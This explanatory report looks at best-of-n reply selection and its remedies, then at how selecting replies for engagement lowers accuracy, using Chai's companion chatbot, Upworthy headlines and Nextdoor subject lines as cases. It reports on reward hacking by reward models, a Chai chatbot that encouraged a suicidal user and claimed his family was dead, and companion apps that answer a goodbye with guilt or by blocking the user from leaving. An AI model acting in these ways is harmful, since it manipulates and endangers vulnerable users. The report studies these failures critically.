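In best-of-n, the number n controls both how widely the system searches and how much it trusts the score. Huang and colleagues separate the two in a method they call InferenceTimePessimism, which has a second setting, β (unrelated to the β in Gao and colleagues' curve). It works as follows:

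1. Draw n replies and score them.
2. Find the cut-off λ at which the average of max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/β) over those replies equals 1. This quantity is each reply's weight.
3. Go through the replies and accept each with a probability proportional to its weight. Return the first one accepted, or an extra draw if none is.

Replies below the cut-off have no chance of being chosen, and the chances of the rest rise linearly with their scores. A reply's weight is the factor by which the method multiplies its probability. The weights have a maximum that doesn't depend on n, so drawing more candidates can't keep making a rare, overrated reply more likely.

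In the example with the nonsense replies, setting β to 0.05 gives a cut-off of about 0.41. The method then makes good replies 9.9 times as likely as before and nonsense 11.9 times as likely. The user sees a good reply 98.8% of the time and nonsense 1.2%, and these rates stay the same however many extra candidates the system draws.

With the right β, the method's regret is within a constant factor of the lower limit for any method. The right β depends on C and ε, which the operator usually doesn't know, so in practice someone has to tune β.

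Huang and colleagues tested both methods on several tasks, including the school mathematics problems of GSM8K. The table gives the percentage change in GSM8K accuracy compared with the generator's single answers. The generator was Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and n was 8,192.

| Reward model (parameters) | Best-of-n | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion) | −5.6 | +0.9 |
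| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | +4.1 | +5.6 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | +12.1 | +12.0 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | +13.1 | +12.4 |

With the weakest reward model, picking the best of 8,192 answers was worse than taking one at random. InferenceTimePessimism avoided that loss but gained almost nothing. With the two strongest reward models, plain best-of-n did at least as well. The comparison also somewhat favours the new method, because the researchers reported its best β but held n fixed for best-of-n. Many of the differences across tasks were not statistically significant. The method therefore seems more useful as protection against a poor reward model than as a general improvement.

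*Soft best-of-n* is simpler. The system draws n candidates and picks one at random, choosing candidate i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its score and λ now sets the strength of selection. Every candidate has an equal chance at λ = 0, and the method approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ grows.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how to set λ. They compare best-of-n to an auction in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. As selection grows stronger, they expect true quality to keep rising, keep falling, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for the turning point, which for soft best-of-n is the λ at which a higher score no longer goes with higher true quality among the chosen replies.

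HedgeTune needs a sample of replies with reliable quality ratings. The researchers suggest getting these from a better judge that is too expensive to run on every reply. In a controlled test, they took 60,000 replies to one prompt and reversed the relation between score and quality in the top 5%. From about n = 50, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen λ achieved about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. When they trained small reward models on a gold model's labels, tuning again avoided the decline in true reward. If a reward model gave worse replies higher scores throughout, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the reward model.

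Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, derived bounds that favour soft selection when the reward model makes errors and ordinary best-of-n when it makes none. They also tested both methods by selecting replies for harmlessness, using another language model's judgements as the ground truth. With a weak reward model, ordinary best-of-n got worse at large n and soft selection reduced the decline, although all the scores lay between about 0.48 and 0.52. In robotics too, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports only a modest benefit from soft selection.

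These methods guard against high scores in general. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method called *caution*, which instead tries to identify the particular replies on which the reward model is likely to be wrong. A second, smaller network is trained, on typical replies only, to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of a reply. Its error is small for replies like those it has seen and larger for unusual ones, so the system subtracts a multiple of that error from the reward before choosing a reply.

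They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and the OASST reward model, training the second network only on GSM8K. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any n, then the accuracy at n = 512.

| Test | Reward alone | Reward with caution | Strangeness penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
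| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline and raised the peak. On the two harder tests, caution worked even better without the reward model, so choosing the most typical answer beat using the reward score at all.

One of their examples suggests why. The reward model ranked a long, wrong solution to a laundry problem near the top of 1,000 candidates, and caution moved it to 996th. Unlike typical solutions, it also ignored the required format for the final answer, so some of the gain may come from choosing answers in the right format.

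Other researchers adapt the method to the scores. For example, Best-of-Tails, described in *Whether or Where?* (2026), estimates how extreme the highest scores are and uses that estimate to set its level of caution.

### Omissions: the side effect of a correct score

Now suppose the reward model predicts exactly how likely the user is to answer each reply. How does choosing replies by this score affect their accuracy, which the score doesn't measure?

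Let S be a reply's score and U its accuracy, both measured in standard deviations from the average of the generator's replies to the same prompt. Suppose that S and U are jointly normal with correlation ρ. Then U splits into a part that follows the score and a part that has nothing to do with it:

U = ρS + √(1 − ρ²)·W,

where W is a standard normal variable independent of S. Best-of-n looks only at S, so it favours neither high nor low values of W, and the average of W among winners stays at zero. The average accuracy of the winner is therefore ρ times the average of its score, which is the expected maximum of n draws given earlier:

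average of U for the winner = ρ × (expected maximum of n).

| n | ρ = −0.1 | ρ = −0.3 | ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.10 | −0.31 | −0.51 |
| 8 | −0.14 | −0.43 | −0.71 |
| 16 | −0.18 | −0.53 | −0.88 |
| 32 | −0.21 | −0.62 | −1.03 |

If the correlation between score and accuracy is −0.3, the highest-scoring of sixteen replies is on average 0.53 standard deviations less accurate than an ordinary reply. A correlation that weak is easy to overlook, because the score accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy.

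A shift of half a standard deviation can make rare failures much more common. Suppose a reply contains a serious false claim whenever its accuracy is in the lowest 10% of what the generator produces. With ρ = −0.3, about 16% of winners contain one at n = 4 and about 22% at n = 16. If only 1% of ordinary replies contain one, the rate roughly triples at n = 16, to about 3% of winners.

The loss grows with every candidate added, starting with the second, but it grows slowly because the expected maximum score also grows slowly. At ρ = −0.3, going from 16 candidates to 32 lowers accuracy by only another 0.09 standard deviations.

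If ρ is zero, selection leaves average accuracy unchanged, and if ρ is positive, selection improves it. A positive ρ is possible because people may be more likely to answer replies that address what they asked, and such replies may also be more accurate, but only measurement can determine the sign of ρ.

That measurement has to be made across replies to the same prompt. Medical questions might lead to both more false claims and more follow-up messages than small talk, which would produce a negative correlation between accuracy and follow-ups across all conversations. But best-of-n chooses only among replies to one prompt, so this correlation would not affect which reply it selects.

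The derivation also assumes that accuracy changes linearly with the score, even at the highest scores. If it doesn't, choosing the top-scoring reply can lower accuracy even when the correlation is zero. Suppose accuracy rises slightly with the score over most of the range but drops sharply in the top 5%, where most replies are sensational and made up. The two effects could cancel and leave ρ at zero, but with sixteen candidates, the winner would still come from that top 5% in 56% of cases.

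A designer can avoid assuming normality by measuring accuracy across the whole range of scores. Let m(u) be the average accuracy of replies at rank u, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. With n candidates and no ties, the winner's average accuracy is the integral of m(u)·n·uⁿ⁻¹ from 0 to 1. To estimate m(u), a company would have to check the accuracy of a sample of candidates at every rank, including losing ones that no user saw.

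### Why the remedies for scoring errors leave omissions in place

The formula for the winner's accuracy assumes only one thing about best-of-n, that it chooses by the score alone, so the same reasoning applies to soft best-of-n, InferenceTimePessimism and using a smaller n. Under the normal model, the average accuracy of the replies chosen by any of these methods equals ρ times their average score. With ρ = −0.3, accuracy falls by 0.3 standard deviations for every standard deviation of engagement gained, so milder selection lowers accuracy less only because it raises engagement less.

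The octopus example shows the same trade-off on a small scale. Ordinary best-of-n always shows the reply with the false claim. Soft best-of-n with λ = 10 shows it 54% of the time, but the average chance of an answer falls from 0.62 to 0.57. Neither method selects replies based on whether they are true.

Making the reward model better at predicting engagement can increase the damage. Suppose that real engagement has a correlation of −0.3 with accuracy, and a noisy reward model's score has a correlation of 0.6 with real engagement. If the noise is unrelated to accuracy, the score's correlation with accuracy is 0.6 × −0.3, or −0.18. The highest-scoring of sixteen replies then loses an average of 0.32 standard deviations of accuracy. A perfect reward model would raise the loss to 0.53, because the company would be selecting more effectively for engagement, which conflicts with accuracy. More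 training data helps with scoring errors, but here it would also increase the loss of accuracy.

Tuning doesn't help either if it uses the same target. Suppose the company runs HedgeTune with users' actual answers as the true reward. If the reward model predicts those answers well, the algorithm will favour stronger selection. It would weaken selection to protect accuracy only if the company included accuracy in the true reward, which would change the goal.

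Caution is a partial exception, because it uses information beyond the score. It would reduce false claims if the second network measured replies containing them as unusual. But a generator may make startling claims often. If a quarter of its replies contain one, such replies are typical, and the network will learn to reproduce them as easily as any others. Caution could also penalise an accurate reply for being written in an unusual way.

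A company can detect a scoring error with an A/B test comparing n = 4 with n = 400, because users answer less often than the reward model predicted. With an omission, the same test looks like a success, because more users answer, as predicted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their experiment, which measured the difference between a reward model and its labels but could not measure any difference between the labels and what people really want, as when raters choose a reply that only appears to do what they asked. Someone has to fact-check the winning replies to find out whether they have become less accurate.

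## Chai: chatbot replies chosen to keep people talking

Chai Research runs an app on which people talk to chatbot characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the app chooses replies. The method closely resembles the octopus example. A language model generates four replies, and the app shows the one that a reward model scores as most engaging.

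Chai's characters are companion chatbots. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining companion chatbot*, distinguishes these from general assistants by their lasting character and continuing relationship with the user. Chai sells subscriptions and shows advertisements, so it has a financial reason to keep people talking.

### How Chai chose a reply

The generator was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Chai trained it further on novels and other literature, after training on ordinary conversations had led to bland replies. The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older language model. In most tests Chai used the smallest version, which has 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth of the generator's size. The reward model took the end of the conversation and a candidate reply as input, and estimated the probability that the reply was engaging.

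Chai took its training labels from what users did:

- The *continuation label* is 1 if the user sent at least K more messages after the reply, and 0 otherwise. With K = 1, only the last reply in a conversation gets a 0. Chai settled on K = 2.
- The *retry label* is 0 if the user pressed a button to get a different reply, and 1 otherwise.
- The combined label is 1 only if the conversation continued and the user did not ask for a different reply.

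In a blog post, Chai Research argued that paid raters would be expensive and poor judges of what other people find engaging. The app was sending more than 70 million replies a day, and users retried about 20% of them. That gave the company about 14 million retry signals a day, over 200 times the number of summary comparisons in Stiennon and colleagues' whole set.

These labels are crude. The continuation label marks the last replies as failures if a user stops writing because her bus has arrived, and it can mark a reply as a success if she writes back only to complain. The retry label counts users as satisfied if they dislike a reply but close the app without pressing the button.

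### Tests of conversation length

Chai ran A/B tests on its users. One group got the chatbot with a reward model and another got it without. Over at least twelve hours, the company compared the two groups' mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sent per session.

More training data lengthened conversations the most. Irvine and colleagues varied the reward model's training set from 62,000 to 24 million examples, and each tenfold increase added about 11 percentage points to the gain in length. With the full set, conversations were about 50% longer than without a reward model, although 14 points of that gain came from changing how much of the conversation the reward model read. Making the reward model ten times larger added only 5 points.

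| Change to the system | Effect on mean conversation length |
|---|---|
| 8 candidates instead of 4 | +6.9% |
| 16 candidates instead of 4 | +13.6% |
| One second of added waiting | −3.0% |
| Two seconds of added waiting | −6.1% |

Each doubling of n added nearly the same amount. This is close to what normally distributed scores would produce, since the expected maximum rises by 0.39 standard deviations from four candidates to eight and by 0.34 from eight to sixteen. The gains were measured from users' behaviour rather than from predictions, so conversations did get longer. The results showed no sign of the decline that Gao and colleagues found, but sixteen candidates is a small number compared with their experiments.

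Chai nevertheless stayed with four candidates because of cost and waiting time. At the measured rate, about four and a half seconds of extra waiting would cancel the gain from using sixteen. The company said testing 32 or more was not feasible because users would have waited too long.

The average also left out every conversation of more than 100 messages. Half of all conversations had ten messages or fewer, but 0.1% had more than 5,000, and a few conversations that long can dominate an average. The cutoff made the statistic more stable, but it also removed the heaviest use, where one would look first for signs of dependence. It can even cause lengthening a conversation to lower the average, because a reply that extends a conversation from 95 messages to 105 removes it from the calculation.

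### Thirty days with three reward models

Chai's main goal was retention, which it defined as the share of new users who send at least one message on day 30. To see how the labels affected retention, Irvine and colleagues gave separate groups of new users chatbots with one of three reward models, or with none, for thirty days. The table compares the result for each reward model with the result for the group that had none.

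| Label the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retry rate | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| User does not retry | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The continuation label lengthened conversations more than six times as much as the retry label did, but it raised retention only half as much. If the margins are standard errors, the gap in retention between these two labels is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The combined label's lead over the retry label alone is small enough to be due to chance. Irvine and colleagues report only relative changes, so a 30% gain could mean that retention rose from 3% to 3.9% or from 10% to 13%.

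One possible explanation is that people answer some replies without enjoying them. A reply that ends on a question or leaves something unresolved may get another message today without giving the user a reason to return next month. Pressing the retry button is a more direct sign of dislike. But the retry model did not reduce retries any more than the continuation model did, so the explanation can't simply be that its users saw fewer replies they wanted to replace.

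The disagreement matters because companies use quick measures to decide what to test next. Chai normally ran a month-long retention test only if a reward model beat the previous best on conversation length. In an earlier test of models trained on 12 million examples each, the continuation model lengthened conversations by 50.9% and the retry model by 20.6%. Under the usual rule, the retry model would not have reached a retention test, although the retry label later did about twice as well on retention as the continuation label.

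Chai also tried predicting users' star ratings, a more direct measure of what people think. Reward models trained to predict ratings of at least two or at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 8.7% and 9.8% respectively. Predicting four stars had no clear effect, perhaps because 84% of ratings were already four stars. Irvine and colleagues did not report retention for these models, and the effect on it may have been better or worse than the modest gains in length suggest.

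### What the tests left out

Irvine and colleagues report no measure of accuracy, safety or wellbeing. Their results show that people talked for longer and came back more often, but not whether the winning replies were more false or more harmful than the losing ones. The paper is also unfinished. The letter X stands in for several numbers, including the gain from setting K to 2, one table appears twice, and a reminder to add an explanation is still in the text. None of this directly affects the thirty-day figures, but it is a reason to treat the details with some caution.

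A month later, Chai did measure one kind of safety. Lu, Korshuk and colleagues (2023) compared five versions of the chatbot in *Safer Conversational AI as a Source of User Delight*. They ran 10,000 replies from each version through an automated classifier for toxic language and averaged its estimates of the probability that each reply was safe. The last three versions also learned from users' rewrites of the chatbot's replies.

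| Version | Safety score | Retention at day 30, relative to the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on fiction | 50.5% | – |
| Also trained on safer fiction | 60.0% | +13.7% |
| Then on users' rewrites, unsafe ones removed | 70.2% | +20.6% |
| Then on all users' rewrites | 45.7% | +27.6% |
| All rewrites, with a live safety filter | 62.2% | +34.5% |

Adding the live filter raised both safety and retention. Removing unsafe rewrites from the training data also raised safety, but retention was lower than when all the rewrites were kept. Safety and engagement therefore had no consistent relationship, even within one app. Lu and colleagues conclude that a safety score between 62.2% and 70.2% is best for retention, but they give no margins of error, and the versions they compare differ in training data as well as in safety.

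The absence of toxic language is also a narrow definition of safety, because a gentle, affectionate reply can encourage someone to harm themselves without using abusive words. In June 2023, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* used a still simpler measure, the share of words in each day's conversations that appeared on a list of words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. A reply talking someone out of suicide could score worse than one encouraging it if it contained more of the listed words.

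### The death of a Belgian user

In March 2023, the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a Chai chatbot called Eliza. He had become very anxious about climate change and more isolated from his family and friends, according to Vice's *'He Would Still Be Here'* (2023). In messages his widow gave to La Libre, the chatbot told him his wife and children were dead and expressed love and jealousy. The Markup (2023) adds that he came to believe Eliza could solve the climate crisis, and that he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if it would save humanity. When he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot encouraged him.

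His widow said he would still be alive without those conversations. Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, Mathieu Michel, called the case "a grave precedent", as Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'* reports.

Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told Vice that the company had worked around the clock on a new feature that put helpful text under conversations about anything unsafe. When Vice's reporters tested the app, it showed a suicide hotline in one of Chai's own examples but still gave dangerous information when they asked for it explicitly. The other co-founder, Thomas Rialan, said it would be wrong to blame the developers of GPT-J, because "all the optimisation towards being more emotional, fun and engaging" was Chai's own work.

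That remark covers everything Chai did to the model, including training it on fiction, not just the reward model. The press reports do not establish which version of the system the man used, and some users in Chai's tests had no reward model. The reports also omit the rejected replies. Selection would have made little difference if all four candidates at some point were harmful, but a great deal if only one was harmful and it was chosen. A model trained on novels can write jealous or melodramatic lines even without selection. Even with complete records, it would be hard to show that other replies would have prevented his death, because suicide usually has several causes.

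The reranker's role in the death is therefore unknown. But nearly every reply he received would have counted as a success under the continuation label, because he kept answering.

### Chai's safeguards since then

Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, questioned Chai and three other companies about the period from July to September 2025. In eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chai reported also using a reward model for safety. On the models Chai hosted itself, this reward model helped prevent replies containing self-harm material, pornography or child sexual abuse material. An outside partner hosted another model and checked users' messages but not the model's replies.

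Chai also told eSafety that it trained its models further on people's conversations, after removing harmful content, and penalised toxic replies with a "Family Friendly Score". When a classifier flagged a message about self-harm, a different model replied. Chai said this model offered resources and tried to calm the situation, but eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages. eSafety relied on the companies' answers and did not test the systems itself, so readers cannot tell from its report how well this model worked. Chai had 6.5 staff responsible for safety and moderation.

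eSafety reports that Chai ended free access to its chatbots in Australia after the regulator's notice. In March 2026, CHAI AI (2026) announced plans to check users' ages through Apple's and Google's systems. Until then it had relied on app-store ratings and on users stating their own age.

Chai's July 2026 press release, *Conversation with CHAI AI* (PR Newswire, 2026), put the company's revenue at more than $100 million a year and its staff at around 15. Apple was reviewing the app at the time. Beauchamp said the new version was the safest yet, but the release includes no test results to compare with the 2023 figures.

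### When users say goodbye

In a system that rewards continued conversation, a reply can make the most difference when the user is about to leave. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion apps respond at that point. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a goodbye, and longer conversations were more likely to contain one.

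The researchers then tested six apps by having a language model play the user, exchange four messages with a character and say goodbye. Two of them classified 200 replies from each app. They counted a reply as manipulative if, for example, it made the user feel guilty, hinted at something the user would miss, ignored the goodbye or described physically stopping the user from leaving.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
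|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% excluding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. De Freitas and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that a company's aims shape how its chatbots behave. One wellness app is weak evidence for that, and the audit could not show whether such replies came from selection, training, instructions or the characters themselves. Chai had the lowest rate of the other five apps, even though it had published a method for selecting replies that keep people talking. But the audit took place about two years later, and Chai had changed its system by then.

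The researchers measured the effect of these replies by having 1,161 people talk to a chatbot for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could then leave or keep talking. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange containing one of the replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they were to stop using such an app.

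| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent, on average | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 46 |
| Has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 48 |
| Begs the user not to leave | 0.93 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies made people send more messages. But the researchers read 250 conversations in which the participant had written back, and in 75% of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Some participants were annoyed, and many were just being polite. A continuation label with K = 1 would mark the chatbot's reply as engaging in all 250 conversations.

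Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a third experiment, with 1,160 people, those who read that the chatbot had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they expected no more enjoyment from continuing. The effect was as strong after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen.

Begging and grabbing made people much more inclined to abandon the app and warn others about it, so a company that tracked retention might notice the harm. Hinting that the chatbot had one more thing to say prolonged conversations most and caused no measurable backlash, so neither conversation length nor retention would give a company a reason to remove it. However, people were reporting what they intended to do about a fictional app after a single exchange, and those who see the same trick repeatedly may react differently.

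### Loneliness and wellbeing

Longer conversations are not necessarily bad for people. De Freitas and colleagues cite their own earlier research, which found that talking to an AI companion relieves loneliness, largely because people feel heard. Part of it followed 314 people who talked to a companion built on GPT-4 for fifteen minutes a day for a week.

A longer experiment had more mixed results. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to different versions of ChatGPT and different kinds of conversation for four weeks. Voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text versions did, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, depended on it more and socialised less with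 other people. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause.

Neither experiment compared a chatbot that selects replies for engagement with the same chatbot without selection. Chai's tests made that comparison, with at least 10,000 new users in each group of a retention test, but Chai did not report how users felt. A short loneliness questionnaire at the start and on day 30 would have provided some evidence, although people who had left the app might not have answered. The wider field has similar gaps, and Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, describes a technology moving faster than the research on it.

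### Lawsuits and rules

The best-known lawsuit over a companion chatbot is against Chai's larger competitor, Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The law scholar Henry Fraser writes that the transcripts in the case show intimate, often sexual conversations in which the boy and the chatbot also discussed suicide. Other families sued too. The company went bankrupt in October 2026. In *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, Harrison Dupré (2026) considers the bankruptcy unsurprising.

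New rules mostly concern who may use companion chatbots and what happens in a crisis. Apple will require an 18+ rating by 12 January 2027 for companion apps that offer romantic or sexual interactions, according to Tech Times UK's *Apple Cracks Down on AI Girlfriends and Boyfriends With Shock 18+ Rule* (2026).

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for suicidal users that includes referring them to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. An earlier version of the bill required operators to take steps against unpredictably timed rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement. The law does not stop a company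 from choosing replies by how likely users are to answer.

China's internet regulator addressed engagement more directly in draft rules on human-like AI services, published for comment in December 2025. Under the draft, providers could not make psychological control, dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. They would have to give users a reminder after two hours of continuous use, and companion services could not obstruct users who wanted to leave. The rule on leaving would clearly cover a chatbot that ignores a goodbye. It is less clear whether choosing whichever of four replies is most likely to get an answer would count as designing for dependence.

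## Headlines and email subject lines chosen by clicks

A news site can choose the best of several candidates without a language model. Its editors write a few headlines for one story, and the site shows each headline to a random group of visitors, then shows the most clicked one to everyone else. The editors act as the generator, and the score is a count of real clicks, whereas Chai's system used a reward model's prediction.

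### Upworthy's headline tests

Upworthy, a US media company founded in 2012 to spread "stuff that matters", tested every article this way. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) reports that Upworthy's editors commonly had to propose 25 headlines for a story and tested only the most promising. *The Upworthy Research Archive, a time series of 32,487 experiments* (Matias, Munger and colleagues, 2021) published the records of all the tests from January 2013 to April 2015. The tests compared 150,817 combinations of headline and image, which Upworthy showed 538 million times and visitors clicked 8.2 million times.

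Editors still made the final choice. They watched the results on a dashboard, decided when to stop a test, and sometimes published a package other than the most clicked one.

Chance also influenced the results. *How A/B testing changes the dynamics of information spreading* (2024) gives a median of four packages and 201 clicks per test, or about 50 clicks per package. A count of 50 typically varies by about 14% by chance. Even if four headlines were equally good, the most clicked would get about 15% more clicks than average.

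### Negative words and clicks

Robertson and colleagues used 22,743 of the tests to study whether negative words attract clicks. A journal had accepted their plan before they saw this part of the data, so they could not adjust their hypotheses to fit the results. They excluded tests in which the headline never varied, which left 12,448 tests with 53,699 headlines. They then counted positive and negative words with a standard dictionary and compared headlines written for the same story.

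In a headline of average length, about fifteen words, each negative word raised the click rate by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so one more negative word would raise the average click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%. A headline that gets 50 clicks would get about one more, and researchers would need a very large set of tests to detect so small an effect.

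Words linked to sadness raised clicks, those linked to joy or fear lowered them, and those linked to anger had no clear effect. Robertson and colleagues had expected fear and anger to raise clicks. They suggest that these emotions may matter more when people share an article publicly than when they click on it in private.

A single word explains little about how well any one headline does. For a story about a girl and some cartoons, the most clicked of four headlines was "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me", with a click rate of 1.10%. The least clicked, at 0.66%, also had a negative word, "troubling". Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023), in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*, analysed 24,333 pairs of headlines from the same archive. They too found that negative words were more common in the winners, but found no significant effect for positive words. Their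 model used eleven features, such as length and pronouns, and correctly identified the winner only 54.42% of the time.

The dictionary is a crude measure of negativity. For example, it counted "shit" as negative in a headline telling cannabis users they would want to "hear this shit". Robertson and colleagues describe the effect as causal, but Upworthy assigned visitors to whole headlines, not to single words, and an editor who added a negative word may also have changed the rest of the headline. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) are more careful in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*. They study 417 tests in which only one of two headlines was a question, and treat the difference in clicks as the effect of the whole headline.

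The archive also has a fault. Matias (2024) explains that an outside scholar noticed suspiciously unequal group sizes in some tests. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. Between June 2013 and January 2014, it seems to have shown every visitor the same headline until the stored copy expired, then shown every visitor the next one. The headlines were therefore shown at different times, and the audience may have changed in between.

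The fault may affect 22% of the tests, and later work such as *TEA-Time* (2026) leaves out the affected period. Robertson et al. and Gligorić et al. repeated their analyses without the suspect tests, and their results barely changed. The effect of negative words therefore seems real for Upworthy's readers in those years, but it may differ for other publishers and periods.

A negative headline can also be accurate, since a story about an injustice may need a negative word. Neither team checked whether the winning headlines described their stories fairly, and the archive doesn't include that information.

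### How picking winners changes the mix

In Gligorić and colleagues' model, a headline with a negative word beats an otherwise similar one without it about 54% of the time. Suppose that 30% of an editor's drafts contain a negative word, and that each of these is 1.2 times as likely to win as a draft without one, which roughly matches the 54% figure. If the site publishes the best of four drafts each time, about 33% of its published headlines will contain a negative word, so one round of selection raises the share only slightly from 30%.

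The change could build up if writers learn from the winners. If each new batch of drafts had the same mix as the previous winners, the share of negative headlines would reach about 62% after ten rounds. No single choice would look extreme, because the negative headline would still win only slightly more often than chance.

However, this calculation assumes that readers' tastes stay the same. Upworthy's later headlines got fewer clicks than its early ones, and Robertson and colleagues suggest that its style worked best while it was new. In *When curiosity gaps backfire*, Aubin Le Quéré and Matias (2025) used 8,977 of the tests to study "curiosity gap" headlines, which hint at a story without saying what it is. Vaguer headlines got more clicks when the other headlines were very concrete, but fewer when the others were already vague. A style can therefore lose its advantage as more headlines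 adopt it. In the headlines Robertson and colleagues studied, positive words were still slightly more common than negative ones, at 2.83% of all words against 2.62%.

Upworthy's success led many other publishers to adopt similar headlines. In March 2015 Upworthy's co-founder Peter Koechley apologised, saying "sorry we kind of broke the internet last year". Facebook announced in 2016 that it had changed its feed to show fewer headlines in that style.

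### Nextdoor's subject lines

Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours, emails its users single posts that might interest them. The subject line used to be the first few words of the post. *Let AI Entertain You* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes the company's attempt to write better subject lines with ChatGPT. One post began "There is a petition in Papillion to try and get". ChatGPT's version, "Support backyard chickens in Papillion, NE!", was more informative but had only 56% of the original's click rate. Zeng and colleagues thought ChatGPT's version looked like a marketing phrase.

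They therefore gave the system two candidate subject lines per post, one from the old rule and one from ChatGPT, and trained a reward model to choose between them. To collect training data, they sent the two lines to separate groups of users and compared the click rates. They dropped posts with fewer than 300 emails and those where the click rates differed by less than 10%. About 50,000 comparisons remained, and ChatGPT's line had the higher click rate in 40% of them.

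The reward model was a small version of GPT-3, fine-tuned to judge whether a subject line was "excellent". Its prompt defined an excellent line as coherent, informative and engaging, but the training labels depended only on clicks.

The best version of the trained model picked the line that got more clicks 66.85% of the time, compared with 42.5% for GPT-3.5 without this training. But the old rule's line had won about 60% of the comparisons, so the trained model was only about seven percentage points better than always choosing that line.

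It also chose ChatGPT's line in only 37% of the cases where that line had won. When it chose that line, it was right 67% of the time. These figures imply that it chose ChatGPT's line for about 22% of posts.

| System | Sessions compared with the old rule |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT writes every subject line | −6.5% |
| ChatGPT copies a phrase from each post | −2.8% |
| The reward model chooses between the copied phrase and the old rule's line | +1% |

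The last system also raised weekly active users by 0.4% and advertising revenue by 1%. Zeng and colleagues give no margins of error, so it is hard to know how precise these gains are. The pattern still makes sense, because ChatGPT's lines did worse on average but better on a minority of posts, and the reward model could find some of those posts.

### Why more candidates raised the score but not engagement

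Zeng and colleagues then had ChatGPT write up to five lines per post and kept the one with the highest reward. The table compares the average score of the kept lines with the average score of a single line. The last column makes the same comparison for random numbers from a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.35.

| Candidates | Nextdoor's reward, relative to one line | Random numbers |
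|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.18 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.29 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 1.36 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 1.42 | 1.41 |

The random numbers produce almost the same gains, although they contain no information about subject lines. The offline result therefore shows only that the reward model gave different lines different scores, not that users would prefer the highest-scoring ones.

When Zeng and colleagues tested larger sets of candidates on users, they found no clear improvement over sets of two. They suggest that noise may have hidden a gain. The groups in this test didn't share stored copies of ChatGPT's subject lines, as they had in the other tests, so random differences in wording could affect the comparison.

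The reward model may also have been poorly suited to ranking five lines that all came from ChatGPT. Every comparison in its training paired a line from the old rule with one from ChatGPT, so it may have learned partly to tell the two kinds apart, which would not help here. The five lines were probably similar to one another, and Zeng and colleagues note that the model made mistakes when two lines were nearly the same. The description also suggests that the larger sets left out the old rule's line, which had won most of the original comparisons.

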